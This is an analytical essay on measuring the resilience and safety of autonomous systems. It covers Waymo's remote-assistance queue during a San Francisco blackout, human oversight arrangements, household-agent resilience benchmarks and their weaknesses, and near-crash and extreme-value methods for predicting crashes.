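In a real queue, a waiting car doesn't reach the next dark signal, so it sends no new requests and the queue grows more slowly. But it may also block the cars behind it, which then send requests of their own.

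### Who absorbed the excess

Much of the work that Waymo couldn't handle fell to the city's emergency services, which were already unusually busy. Dispatchers received about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day, and calls to the fire department rose by 58%. SFMTA reports that dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The mayor eventually contacted the company directly.

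The city counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, Waymo cars blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was 41 minutes late. The agency believes the true numbers are higher because its staff put the emergency before record-keeping. The filing and the agency's letter of December 2025 are both evidence of obstruction rather than injury.

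In Woods's terms, the city was a neighbour lending capacity to Waymo, but it had little to spare and hadn't agreed to lend any. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's emergency department, told the March hearing that her colleagues had become the "default roadside assistance" for these cars. Waymo's representatives accepted that the company relied too much on emergency crews.

All three of Woods's breakdown patterns appear in this case. The growing queue is decompensation, and the confirmation checks were an outdated approach kept from when the fleet was smaller. Waymo told the hearing that it had not cancelled trips at once because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations. This was reasonable for the passengers but kept cars on streets that the city was trying to clear, so Waymo and the city were working at cross-purposes. However, such broad categories are easy to apply afterwards,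 so the fit only weakly supports the theory.

Evidence from before the blackout is more useful. On 8 June 2025, six months earlier, dispatchers called the same hotline five times during another emergency in San Francisco and spent 38 minutes on the phone without getting an effective response. As in the blackout, Waymo dealt with the problem only after a message from the mayor. The city therefore already had evidence that the hotline could fail during an emergency. Anyone tracking how long callers waited could have seen the problem, but Waymo's crash rate would have looked normal.

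### What Waymo changed

Waymo made two main changes to prevent a repeat. An internal alert now goes off when requests about dead traffic signals suddenly increase. Staff can also mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars more information and reduces the number of requests. Chinmay Jain, the company's product director, said that cars in such a region don't need to contact remote staff at dead signals (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

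In the invented example, cutting requests by a third, from 120 a minute to 80, would stop the queue from growing without extra staff. This is probably the most efficient fix for the next blackout. But both changes are tied to dark traffic signals, so they make the system more robust to only one kind of disturbance. An earthquake could block hundreds of streets with rubble while the signals stayed on, and neither change would help much. An alert based on how long requests wait, whatever they are about, would cover more emergencies.

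Dropping the confirmation checks also carries a risk. If none of the 7,000 crossings ended in a collision, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of about one collision per 2,300 crossings. But staff had confirmed some of those crossings, possibly the hardest ones, so the record is weaker evidence of how the cars would perform without help.

Some other ideas from the hearing are closer to graceful extensibility. Bilal Mahmood, the city supervisor who called the hearing, wanted Waymo to be able to bring in a much larger workforce during emergencies. The supervisors also discussed whether workers from companies such as DoorDash could help stalled cars. Waymo said it had increased training for its emergency hotline dispatchers and created a system for handling the most urgent problems first. Extra people and better prioritization would help in almost any crisis, as long as the people can reach the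 cars and know what to do.

### Testing for saturation

Several critics want companies to prove in advance that they can cope. Axios reports that Koopman proposed mock disaster drills with city officials. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), he argued for requiring proof that robotaxis could handle an earthquake. The same article reports that Missy Cummings of George Mason University wants regulators to control how robotaxi companies use remote assistance. Smart Cities Dive quotes a paper in which law professor Matthew Wansley and a co-author propose requiring companies to take part in simulated emergencies. SFMTA asks for emergency plans, discussion exercises and on-road drills, with requirements that increase with fleet size.

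A simulation of the whole service could contain many cars, the streets and the remote staff. In at least some runs the staff should be real people, because people under pressure may work faster, make more mistakes or skip steps. The test could run like this:

1. Raise the number of requests in steps, and hold each level long enough to see whether the queue settles or keeps growing.
2. Remove half the staff, or cut the phone network in one district, without changing the demand.
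3. Make many cars need help at once in the same few streets, so that they get in each other's way.
4. Return everything to normal and time how long the backlog takes to clear.

Waiting times can give an early sign of saturation, because requests arrive irregularly and short queues form even when staff can keep up on average. If requests arrive at random, and we treat the whole team as one very fast worker, a standard queueing formula gives the average time to an answer as 1/(μ − λ). With the invented capacity of 80 requests a minute, the results are:

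| Requests per minute | Capacity in use | Average time to an answer |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 38% | 1.2 seconds |
| 60 | 75% | 3 seconds |
| 76 | 95% | 15 seconds |
| 79 | 99% | 60 seconds |
| 80 or more | All of it | Keeps growing |

At 76 requests a minute, nothing has failed and every car gets an answer, but the average answer takes more than 12 times as long as on a normal day. A company would get some warning from tracking that average, but almost none from counting only stranded cars.

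Testers should also record the shape of the decline, meaning how quickly the service gets worse beyond its limit. Suppose two fleets have the same staff. Fleet A's cars wait wherever they happen to be. Fleet B's cars do the same until the wait reaches one minute, after which any car that is about to need help parks before asking. If the requests arrive steadily, this happens:

| Requests per minute | Fleet A: cars blocking a lane after 15 minutes | Fleet B: most cars blocking a lane at any moment | Fleet B: parked cars waiting after 15 minutes |
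|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90 | 150 | 80 | 150 |
| 100 | 300 | 80 | 300 |
| 120 | 600 | 80 | 600 |

Fleet B's passengers wait as long as fleet A's, but an ambulance can get past. Below 80 requests a minute the two fleets look identical, so neither a test of one car nor a year of ordinary service would distinguish them. However, if the district has only 200 free parking spaces, fleet B fills them after five minutes at 120 requests a minute, and the test should run long enough to reveal this limit.

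Finally, testers should record who takes on the work that exceeds capacity. A company's own figures may hold steady because firefighters are pushing its cars aside. Testers can count the minutes dispatchers spend on the phone, the cars outsiders move and the delays to buses and ambulances. In a hospital, they could count how often nurses stop work to free a robot.

If a planned test is always a blackout, developers will prepare for blackouts, and the test may measure only robustness. But a queue builds up in the same way whatever causes the requests, so testers can keep the cause secret and change it each time. They would then be testing how the service behaves at its limit, which is what the theory is about. They still couldn't test every surprise, such as one that makes the staff's instructions wrong.

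Woods describes internet companies that welcome small failures, even during important periods, because they learn from them which skills and tools they will need in a bigger failure. Afterwards they review what happened without blaming anyone. A robotaxi company could do something similar by withdrawing a fifth of its remote staff for ten minutes on a quiet night and monitoring waiting times. It would have to be more careful than an internet company, because its stalled cars can obstruct a fire engine.

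### The argument for bounded autonomy

In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) argue that society should not leave machines to operate alone in a serious crisis. AI systems learn from past data, which prepares them for normal variation. In a crisis, one failure can set off others across connected services such as electricity and communications, and people may understand the causes only afterwards, if ever. A machine without suitable rules for the situation may fail to act, repeat an earlier response or behave erratically. Sharma and Pursiainen do not expect more advanced technology to eliminate such surprises.

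Their answer is bounded autonomy, in which machines act alone only within limits that people set. They distinguish four ways of dividing the work:

| Arrangement | Who decides | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|
| Human out of the loop | The machine, within preset limits | Balancing an electricity grid within milliseconds |
| Human on the loop | The machine, but a person can override it | Routine operation and maintenance |
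| Human in the loop | The machine must wait for a person's approval | Restoring a service after a failure |
| Human in command | People set the goals and limits for the whole system | Managing a disaster |

For transport, they recommend a human on the loop in routine operation, and a human in the loop or in command in emergencies.

The blackout complicates part of this advice. Waymo's confirmation check required a human response during an emergency, and cars stood in intersections while they waited for it. The cars already had a workable rule for dark signals and had crossed thousands of them. Waymo also says it can't always tell whether a stopped car really needed the help it received. The shortage that evening was of human attention, though this doesn't prove that the cars would have been safe without the checks.

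People also did things that the cars could not. Waymo's managers realised that the power company's estimates for restoring electricity were too optimistic, suspended the service and began taking cars off the streets. Firefighters moved a car that was blocking their colleagues. These actions support Sharma and Pursiainen's case for keeping people in command. But the blackout is a weak test of their main claim, because Waymo had planned for dark traffic lights and was surprised only by how many cars sent queries about them at once.

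The two kinds of human control differ in how much work they create. When a person has to approve each crossing, the work grows with the number of cars and dark signals. A manager who marks a whole region as blacked out makes a single decision that covers every car in it. A fleet can grow from 800 cars to 8,000 without needing ten times as many managers, but it would need about ten times as many people approving crossings, unless the cars requested approval less often. But a mistaken instruction from a manager would affect every car it covers at once.

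Sharma and Pursiainen recognise some of this problem. They warn that a stream of alerts can overload operators, that stress worsens human judgement, and that the right arrangement depends on how quickly someone has to respond. Their proposal allows full automation for urgent tasks. But they base it on earlier research and general argument, not an experiment, and they don't say how many people each arrangement would need when thousands of machines request help at once.

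A rule that requires human approval should also state how many requests the staff can handle in a busy hour and what the machine must do if nobody answers. Smith has long argued for a minimum standard for the safe state that a car must reach by itself. He thinks a car that pauses in a live traffic lane to wait for help, in a way that a human driver would not, arguably belongs at level 3 of driving automation, where the system can still depend on a person to take over, rather than at level 4, where it must manage alone.

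## A benchmark that scores household agents on resilience

Most of the tests described so far measure one ability at a time. *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System*, which researchers in China and Singapore published in August 2026, scores recovery, stability and tolerance of stress on the same tasks. It uses 400 simulated tasks to compare ten ways of building a household agent around a language model.

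The tasks follow a style that Chang, Chhablani and colleagues developed in *PARTNR* (2024) for robots that share housework with a person. One *PARTNR* instruction is to bring two cups to the kitchen, fill them and take them to the dining table. A program turns this into three conditions and checks the whole run against them. An agent that fills the cups but leaves them in the kitchen has completed 67% of the task but has not succeeded. The August study keeps these outcome measures. It also disturbs the agents by changing the physical scene, the state of objects or the wording of the instruction, and scores how they carry on.

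### Recovery cost

Recovery cost is the extra effort an agent spends between leaving its normal course and returning to acceptable performance. The researchers define "normal" using undisturbed or reference runs at the same stage of the same kind of task. Matching the stage is sensible because searching for a cup takes more effort than putting one down.

At each step they look for three kinds of excess: thinking (planning and perception), movement (navigation and retries) and what they call state debt (lost progress and accumulated risk). Each excess is

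z = max(0, actual − normal) / normal,

so doing better than normal earns nothing. They then adjust each excess for how much it usually varies, which gives three numbers, g₁, g₂ and g₃, and combine them:

g = √((g₁² + g₂² + g₃²) / 3).

The recovery cost adds this up over the steps of the recovery:

C = (1/W) × Σ (step's duration / normal duration) × g,

where W is the work that would normally remain at the moment the trouble began.

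Suppose a robot goes to fetch a cup that someone has moved. A normal step at this stage takes ten seconds, including four of thinking, with two movements and a risk score of 1, and six units of work remain. This simplified calculation skips the adjustment for usual variation:

| Step | Thinking | Movements | Risk | Duration | Excesses | g | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the cup missing | 12 s | 2 | 1 | 20 s | 2, 0, 0 | 1.15 | 2.3 |
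| Searches the room | 8 s | 6 | 1 | 30 s | 1, 2, 0 | 1.29 | 3.9 |
| Takes the cup from beside a hot pan | 4 s | 4 | 3 | 20 s | 0, 1, 2 | 1.29 | 2.6 |

The total is 8.8, and dividing it by the six units of work remaining gives a recovery cost of about 1.5. If only two units had remained, the same recovery would have scored 4.4. Dividing by remaining work makes sense for measuring efficiency, but reaching past a hot pan is equally dangerous early or late in a task.

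The first step would also have received the same penalty if the robot had thought for the normal four seconds but tripled its risk score. The full formula weights thinking time and risk differently, but the weights depend on how much each quantity usually varies, not on how much harm it could do.

### Stability and stress capacity

To measure stability, the researchers use a program that estimates at each moment how well the rest of the task will go. If the estimate jumps about, the run was probably erratic. They combine the jumps into a fluctuation score, ℓ, and then compare runs before and after a small change in the instruction or conditions:

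β = the largest value of |ℓ(changed run) − ℓ(original run)| / (size of the change).

If rewording an instruction raises ℓ from 0.5 to 0.6, and the change has a size of 0.5, the result is 0.2. Lower values count as more stable.

This is a fair test when the new wording means the same as the old, because the agent has no reason to act differently. It is less fair when the conditions change, since a careful robot should stop and replan when it meets a wet floor. An agent can also get a perfect β by hesitating equally in both runs.

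Stress capacity is the highest level of disturbance at which an agent still performs acceptably. At each level λ, from 0 to 1, the researchers calculate five ratios, each of which is at least 1 when the agent meets the requirement:

- progress ÷ the minimum progress
- conditions satisfied ÷ the minimum share
- the maximum recovery cost ÷ the actual cost
- the maximum instability ÷ the actual instability
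- the maximum constraint violations ÷ the actual violations

The operating margin and stress capacity are based on the worst runs rather than an average over all runs. The operating margin, M(λ), is the average of the K lowest ratios minus 1, where K is at least 2. The stress capacity, λ*, is the highest λ at which M(λ) is zero or more.

Averaging can hide a safety failure. Suppose an agent breaks constraints 25% more than the limit allows, for a ratio of 0.8, and its other ratios are 1.25, 1.3, 1.4 and 1.5. With K set to 2, the margin is (0.8 + 1.25)/2 − 1, or 0.025, so the agent passes. The researchers also define a stricter margin for single runs that uses only the lowest ratio, and the agent fails that one at −0.2. They prefer the average for stress capacity because it is less rigid. Some flexibility is reasonable when measuring progress, but under Koopman and Widen's definition of safety,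 good progress would not make up for a broken safety constraint.

Stress capacity also shows where an agent's limit is but not what happens beyond it, so it is closer to what Woods calls robustness than to graceful extensibility. A graph of M(λ) would show part of the decline beyond the limit.

### Results for the ten methods

Among successful runs, disturbances raised the average recovery cost, a measure of extra effort, from 11.6 to 36.3. This increase is expected because disturbances create extra work, but it shows that the score responds to them.

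The comparison between methods is more informative:

| Method | Recovery cost (lower is better) | β (lower is better) | Stress capacity (higher is better) | Success rate | Simulated steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SayCan | 38.5 | 0.28 | 0.78 | 57.0% | 4,682 |
| Reflexion | 57.3 | 0.30 | 0.66 | 56.3% | 4,390 |
| CoPAL | 11.9 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 55.8% | 4,846 |
| SMART-LLM | 28.2 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 55.7% | 5,085 |
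| Baseline planner | 25.0 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 53.0% | 3,671 |
| Inner Monologue | 43.5 | 0.15 | 0.53 | 49.5% | 3,670 |
| AgentEvolver | 19.2 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 48.8% | 3,084 |
| ReAct | 6.5 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 38.5% | 3,374 |
| CLARE | 21.6 | 0.34 | 0.72 | 28.4% | 4,249 |
| CycleVLA | 35.5 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 22.2% | 4,688 |

Reflexion has the agent write itself notes about its mistakes, while CoPAL corrects its plan when an action fails. The two succeed about equally often, but Reflexion's recovery cost is 4.8 times as high. This is the study's best example of a difference that success rates don't show. CoPAL was not quicker overall, though, because it used about 10% more simulated steps.

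No method leads on every measure. CoPAL has the highest stress capacity, Inner Monologue is the most stable, ReAct has the lowest recovery cost, and SayCan succeeds most often. The researchers conclude that buyers should choose according to the problems they expect, which is reasonable if the scores measure what their names suggest.

A high stress capacity does not mean that an agent usually completes its tasks. CycleVLA has a capacity of 0.72 but completes only 22.2% of its tasks, while SMART-LLM has a capacity of 0.40 and completes 55.7%. Either the minimum requirements are very lenient or good ratios are making up for bad ones.

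### Low cost and giving up

ReAct, which alternates between written reasoning and actions, may have the lowest recovery cost because it recovers efficiently or because it gives up. The formula needs a time when the agent returns to acceptable performance, and the paper gives no rule for runs in which that never happens. If the sum stops when the run ends, giving up can produce a low recovery cost. The robot in the example would have a recovery cost of about 0.4 if it gave up when it found the cup missing, compared with 1.5 if it fetched the cup. If the researchers leave out runs without a recovery, ReAct's average covers only the problems it overcame, which were probably the easier ones.

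Giving up doesn't explain low recovery costs in general. If it did, the methods that fail most often would have the lowest recovery costs, but CycleVLA fails most often and has a recovery cost of 35.5. Across the ten methods, the rank correlation between recovery cost and success rate is only about 0.37, which could easily be due to chance. ReAct took fewer steps than every method except AgentEvolver, but this fits both explanations.

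One way to check ReAct's lead is to charge a fixed cost, F, for each failure. If the published costs describe successful runs only, the averages become

ReAct: 0.385 × 6.5 + 0.615 × F

CoPAL: 0.558 × 11.9 + 0.442 × F

CoPAL ranks ahead of ReAct whenever F, the penalty for failing a task, is more than about 24. That would not be a harsh penalty, since six of the ten methods have an average recovery cost above it. ReAct therefore ranks first only if failure carries almost no penalty.

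*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) builds a similar penalty into a benchmark for software agents. The penalty is 1 minus the ratio of the fewest steps needed to the steps taken, and any failed run that met a fault gets the maximum of 1. An agent that finishes in eight steps when four would do gets 0.5, while one that meets a fault and quits after a single step gets 1. Runs that never reach the fault count as zero in the average, so an agent can still lower its penalty by quitting before it reaches one.

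### Three attempted improvements

The researchers also used the scores to find and repair weaknesses in a planner. To improve recovery, they gave it hints after a failure, such as to look at the scene again. For stability, they gave it a record of finished and unfinished subtasks. For stress tolerance, they added a monitor that detects when the agent keeps waiting or receiving the same feedback, and prompts it to do something useful or stop.

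| Aim of the change | Recovery cost | Step-by-step instability | β | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery | 59.1 → 33.7 | 0.288 → 0.208 | 0.6834 → 0.6870 | 89% → 82% |
| Stability | 51.0 → 43.0 | 0.319 → 0.255 | 0.6788 → 0.6772 | 90% → 75% |
| Stress tolerance | 36.7 → 99.6 | 1.459 → 0.722 | 0.6917 → 0.6371 | 83% → 92% |

The first change cut recovery cost by 43%, the clearest improvement of the three. But completion also fell, so some of the reduction may have come from agents giving up sooner.

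The second change, which was designed to improve stability, barely affected the main stability score. β fell by 0.0016, or 0.24%, and the smallest margin of error that the paper gives for β in the main comparison is 0.007. The researchers also point to a 20% fall in the step-by-step version of the score, but the changes aimed at recovery and stress tolerance did more for stability on that measure, cutting it by 28% and 51%. Completion also fell by 15 percentage points after the stability change. These results are poor evidence that developers can use the scores to decide what to fix.

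After the third change, recovery cost nearly tripled while completion rose. The researchers see a trade-off between kinds of resilience. Recovery cost may also have risen because the agent now finishes difficult runs in which it used to stall, which would bring long struggles into the average for the first time. The paper doesn't give stress capacity before and after this change. It reports only that the stress test was incomplete for the original version and complete for the new one, which doesn't show that the agent can tolerate more stress.

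The unmodified planner's recovery cost was 59.1, 51.0 and 36.7 in the three comparisons. Different tasks may explain the variation, but the paper gives no margins of error for these figures. The second change reduced recovery cost by eight points, which is about the difference between the unmodified planner's results in the first two comparisons.

### The judge and the missing details

A language model judge supplies part of the data. It reads the instruction, the state of the simulated home, the agent's actions and the feedback, then rates the agent's progress, good sense and efficiency. The program that estimates how well a run is going uses these ratings, so they affect β directly and stress capacity indirectly. Recovery cost relies mainly on system logs.

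An inconsistent judge can make a steady agent look unstable. If the judge gives the same action 0.6 on one reading and 0.8 on another, the fluctuation score rises even though the agent did nothing differently. The researchers could check for this by having the judge rate the same recordings twice. The paper does not report such a check, or how often the judge agrees with people.

Other studies suggest that AI judges can be unreliable. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 of them on recordings of 2,197 attempts by robots. The best judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing would give 0.5, and the judges tended to assume success when the evidence was unclear. Newer models may do somewhat better. *AgentRoboCritic* (Du, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-6 Astra with human annotators on 400 robot actions, and the model agreed with them on the outcome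 79% of the time. Agreement rose above 90% after the annotators reconsidered the disagreements, but they did not re-examine the cases where they had agreed with the model, so any shared mistakes remained. When the researchers withheld the purpose of each action, agreement fell to 25%, mostly because the model then called the outcome unverifiable. The judge in the household study has an easier job in one respect, since it receives the simulator's description of the scene. But it has to assess whether an action was sensible, which is harder to define than whether a gripper closed on a cup.

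The results also depend on the thresholds, whose values the paper does not state. If the maximum recovery cost were 60, Reflexion's average of 57.3 would give a ratio of 1.05, which passes. With a maximum of 40, the ratio would be 0.70. The paper also leaves the full description of the disturbances, the settings for each method and the statistical checks to its code repository. A reader of the paper alone cannot tell, for example, how far objects had moved or how unclear the instructions had become at the stress level of 0.85 that CoPAL withstood.

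The researchers argue that resilience is a property of the whole system, not just an effect of the language model's size. They found similar patterns with three models, but all three have seven or eight billion parameters, so the comparison provides almost no evidence about the effect of size. Among the software agents that Zhu and colleagues tested, larger open models recovered more often, although recovery improved much more slowly with size than ordinary task success did.

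None of the trials used a physical robot, and the researchers leave that for future work. Results on a physical robot could differ greatly from those in simulation. Chang and colleagues found that household agents did worse when they had to rely on learned skills and their own perception instead of perfect simulated ones. Under the harder conditions, the best agents completed 30% of tasks, while people completed 93%. The survey *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) notes that safety benchmarks for embodied agents remain concentrated in household simulators.

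### Safety or task completion

Only two parts of the scores directly concern safety. One of the three kinds of excess in recovery cost includes accumulated risk, and one of the five ratios in stress capacity is based on constraint violations. β has no safety component.

The results table has no column for risk or violations either. CoPAL's recovery cost may be low because it finds lost objects quickly and safely, or because it takes the shortest route past the hot pan. Recovery cost can penalise a robot for being careful, as the performance-loss score does with the dropped cup.

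The benchmark therefore mostly measures how efficiently and steadily a robot completes tasks when something goes wrong. This is useful to know, and a household robot that needs fewer retries may also have fewer chances to knock something over. But the paper doesn't measure injuries or damage, so its scores can't be used to rank the ten methods by safety. The researchers could easily improve the benchmark by reporting the risk and violation figures separately, since they already need both to calculate the published scores.

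### Other process benchmarks from 2026

*LIBERO-RECOVER* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects 2,178 situations in which robot models went wrong and tests whether six models can finish the task from there. On one group of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 98% of the time from the usual starting positions but only 16% from these failures. The rankings also changed. On another group, for example, Wan2-Policy beat GR00T-N1.5 by 14 percentage points from the usual starting positions but trailed it by five from the failures.

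The benchmark's recovery success rate counts every failure to recover, so a model gets no credit for giving up. But its consistency score is 1 minus the standard deviation of a model's recovery rates across tasks, so a model that never recovered would score a perfect 1. Cosmos-Predict2-Policy and Wan2-Policy were the most consistent, but they were also the two worst models on three of the four task groups when they only had to retry a failed action. The researchers suggest that these models are steadier because they learn how actions change the world, but uniformly poor recovery would produce the same score.

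Du and colleagues studied GPT-6 Astra controlling robot arms directly. The model stated the purpose of each action, and a critic marked the action as achieved or failed. Half of the successful runs contained at least one failed action. By the end of the run, the model had recovered from 57.7% of the failures they analysed, but from only about one in three cases of misalignment. These percentages are easier to interpret than a recovery cost of 57.3 because they account for the failures the model never fixed. However, they are not fully independent, since the critic was also GPT-6 Astra. The critic's labels include unintended collisions, which matter for safety, but most of the other labels concern failures of skill, such as closing the gripper on the edge of an object.

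*SafeRelBench* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures safety most directly. Its simulated household tasks include 248 in which the arrangement of objects creates a hazard, for example when one object rests on another that the agent has to move. The agent must deal with the hazard before taking the risky action, as in part of IS-Bench. The main safety score is the share of all tasks that the agent completes without breaking any safety condition, so an agent that does nothing scores zero.

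Seven models completed between 52% and 73% of these tasks, but only 16% to 40% safely. GPT-5.4 scored highest on both measures, yet about 45% of the tasks it completed involved a safety violation. Yang and colleagues also ran control tasks without the hazardous arrangements, and most models did much better on them. But the controls still contained other hazards. GPT-5.4 completed 86% of the controls matched with the container tasks but only 3% safely, compared with 34% completed safely on the container tasks.

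## Whether process measures predict harm

A household agent that recovers efficiently when a cup has been moved may also hurt fewer people, but nobody has compared its process scores with injuries in real homes. Road safety researchers have worked on a similar problem for decades, using near misses and other frequent events as "surrogate safety measures" to estimate the rate of rare harm. A robot's process measures are evidence about safety only if they can also be used to estimate the rate of harm.

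### Three tests

A process measure belongs in a safety decision if it meets three conditions:

1. It separates systems with equal outcomes. Speed at the blind corner does this for the two delivery robots.
2. It predicts later harm on new data. Robots that take corners fast this year should injure more people next year, including robots that nobody used to develop the measure.
3. Improving it reduces harm. If developers make the robots slow down at corners, injuries should fall.

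A measure can predict harm and still be a poor target. Knipling (2015), a truck safety specialist, gives examples from medicine. Some heart drugs improve cardiac function without helping patients live longer, and some diabetes treatments lower blood sugar without reducing complications or deaths.

| Measure | Separates equal outcomes | Predicts later harm | Improving it reduces harm |
|---|---|---|---|
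| Near-crashes of human drivers | Yes | Linked to crashes in the same period | Not shown |
| Hard braking and other sudden movements | Yes | Yes for young drivers; for roads, only a link with past crashes | Not shown |
| Time-based conflicts | Yes | Mixed results | Some evidence from road design |
| Anticipation in paired tests | Yes | Not tested | Only in simulation, with setbacks |
| Recovery from imposed disturbances | Yes | Not tested | Not tested |
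| Waiting times for remote help | Yes, in principle | One warning before a blackout | Not tested |
| Household resilience scores | Yes | Not tested | Not tested |

All the evidence from real crashes in this table concerns human drivers or the roads they use, so the case that process measures predict harm from robots still depends heavily on an analogy with people.

### Near-crashes

The 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study used cameras and sensors to record people's everyday driving. *Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes* (Guo, Klauer and colleagues, 2010) compared the study's 68 crashes with its 760 near-crashes, in which somebody had to brake or swerve close to the vehicle's limits to avoid contact. With each additional near-crash, a driver's expected number of crashes was 1.23 times as high. The published standard error gives a 95% interval of about 1.14 to 1.33.

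The association is clear, but it covers the same drivers over the same period, so it isn't a forecast. Most of the crashes were also minor, because the researchers counted any contact with an object as a crash. Knipling, in *Naturalistic Driving Events*, notes that police recorded only 12 of the crashes and that five caused injuries. Among large trucks, he adds, crashes with a death or definite injury make up 11% of police-recorded crashes but 80% to 90% of the known harm.

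Guo and colleagues consider near-crashes a good surrogate for crashes if the two have similar causes and their frequencies rise and fall together. The second condition holds very well for weather, with a correlation of 0.99. But Knipling notes that the correlation is only 0.18 for the events that set off the danger, such as an object in the road. Single-vehicle events made up 54% of crashes but 8% of near-crashes.

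In Guo and colleagues' study, drivers reacted in 95% of the near-crashes but only 66% of the crashes. When the danger was the vehicle ahead, they reacted in 100% of the near-crashes and 36% of the crashes. Part of this gap follows from the definition, since a near-crash requires a successful evasive manoeuvre. The researchers don't see the gap as a flaw in using near-crashes, because they want to study risk factors such as drowsiness rather than last-second responses. For a robot, however, failing to react may be the whole problem. A car that never detects a certain kind of pedestrian will have few near-crashes with them, because it either hits them or they get out of the way.

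Process measures can be badly misleading. In one set of recordings that Knipling cites, truck drivers had 1.9 times the risk of a "safety-critical event", usually a hard brake or swerve, when observers rated them less fatigued. Drowsy drivers make fewer sudden manoeuvres, so a company that counted these events would conclude that tired drivers were safer.

Later evidence on whether near-crashes can stand in for crashes is mixed. Jonasson and Rootzén (2014), in *Internal validation of near-crashes in naturalistic driving studies*, re-examined the 100-Car data and found a severe discrepancy between near-crashes and crashes in which the driver ran into the vehicle ahead. They concluded that these crashes had little relevance for improving safety, so the discrepancy may be partly due to the many minor collisions in the crash count. *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes*,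 from Virginia Tech, supports using near-crashes of high or moderate severity. Even Knipling accepts matching one kind of event to one kind of crash, such as hard braking to forward collisions in traffic, but he objects to adding up unrelated events and treating the total as a measure of danger.

### Hard braking

Data on hard braking is much easier to collect. *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) compared hard braking recorded through Google's Android Auto with police-reported crashes on about 100,000 stretches of road in California and 65,500 in Virginia. Eighteen times as many stretches had a hard-braking event as had a recorded crash.

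Roads with more hard braking per mile had more crashes, after adjustments for road type, ramps and lanes. The slope of the crash rate against the logarithm of the braking rate was 0.23 in Virginia and 0.02 in California. If the researchers used natural logarithms, doubling the braking rate goes with 17% more crashes in Virginia but only about 1% more in California. Both results are statistically significant, but the California one is too small to be much use by itself.

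Li and colleagues used braking data from a recent month and crash data from previous years, so the study shows that people brake hard on crash-prone roads, not that braking predicts future crashes. It also compares roads rather than drivers. A careful driver may often brake hard on a badly designed slip road, so a robotaxi company can't assume that its own braking rate indicates crash risk in the same way.

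There is some evidence that process measures predict harm for individual people. *Measuring Risky Driving Behavior Using an mHealth Smartphone App* cites earlier research in which young drivers who made more sudden stops, starts and turns were more likely to crash later. Young drivers make these movements four to five times as often as adults.

Road engineers also have some evidence that reducing conflicts reduces harm. After they extended left-turn bays, analyses of collisions and of conflicts gave consistent estimates of the improvement. But the engineers changed the road, which plausibly made both collisions and conflicts rarer. A developer who trains a car to have fewer conflicts may not reduce collisions.

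### Extreme value theory

A count of conflicts doesn't show how close each one came to a crash. With extreme value theory, researchers can use that information to estimate how often crashes would happen, even if none has happened yet. Hydrologists use the same mathematics to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records.

Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026), in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, use a common version of the method. It works like this:

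1. For each encounter between two vehicles, find the smallest time to collision. A value of zero is a crash.
2. Keep only the encounters below a threshold, u, such as one second.
3. Fit a curve, called the generalised Pareto distribution, to how far below the threshold these encounters fall. Its scale, σ, describes how widely they spread, and its shape, ξ, describes how quickly the most extreme ones die out.
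4. Extend the curve to zero to find R, the probability that an encounter below the threshold ends in a crash:

R = (1 + ξu/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The expected number of crashes is then R multiplied by the number of such encounters. Suppose a fleet has 200 encounters below one second, and σ is 0.25. The answer depends heavily on ξ:

| Shape, ξ | Probability that a conflict ends in a crash | Crashes expected from 200 conflicts |
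|---|---|---|
| 0 (the limiting case) | 1.8% | 3.7 |
| −0.1 | 0.6% | 1.2 |
| −0.2 | 0.03% | 0.06 |
| −0.25 | 0 | 0 |

If ξ is estimated at −0.1 from 200 conflicts, the margin of error is about 0.12 either way. The data could therefore fit any of the first three rows, although the fitted σ would also shift and somewhat reduce the differences between them. In the last row the curve stops at zero, so the model gives crashes zero probability.

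Liu, Prato and Markkula tested the method on five junctions in Leeds. They simulated an hour of traffic at each junction five times, then compared the predicted crashes with police records. When a machine learning model trained on real traffic drove the simulated cars, the predictions fell within the 95% interval of the real crash rate at all five junctions. When they pooled the five simulated hours, this held at only three junctions. With a traditional rule-based model, which they did not calibrate to the junctions, every prediction was zero or statistically invalid.

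The match at all five junctions is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the junctions had so few crashes that the intervals are very wide. A guess of 1.5 crashes a year at every junction would also have fallen inside all five. The paper's formula also appears to leave out the number of conflicts. It multiplies R, the probability for a single conflict, by the number of observation periods in a year. Including the number of conflicts would raise the predictions many times over, and they would probably no longer fit the intervals.

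The study gives stronger evidence against counting simulated crashes directly. At one junction, the machine learning model produced crashes at a rate of 47,304 a year, whereas the police had recorded fewer than three a year. The model's training data contained many near misses but hardly any crashes.

Researchers have begun to apply extreme value theory to data from automated vehicles. Some use the vehicles as sensors. Anis and Zhou (2025), in *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR*, use near misses to estimate crash risk along whole corridors, which measures the safety of the streets more than that of the cars that recorded them. Wu, Rahrovani and colleagues (2026), in *Vehicle-Level Safety Validation of AD/ADAS Systems via Extreme Value Analysis*, come closer to measuring the safety of the vehicle itself. They applied the theory to field data from Volvo cars, using the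 braking a car would need to avoid a collision relative to the braking it can manage. They estimated the average time between failures from this measure, with a confidence interval. The estimate would count as predicting harm only if it matched the crashes the cars went on to have.

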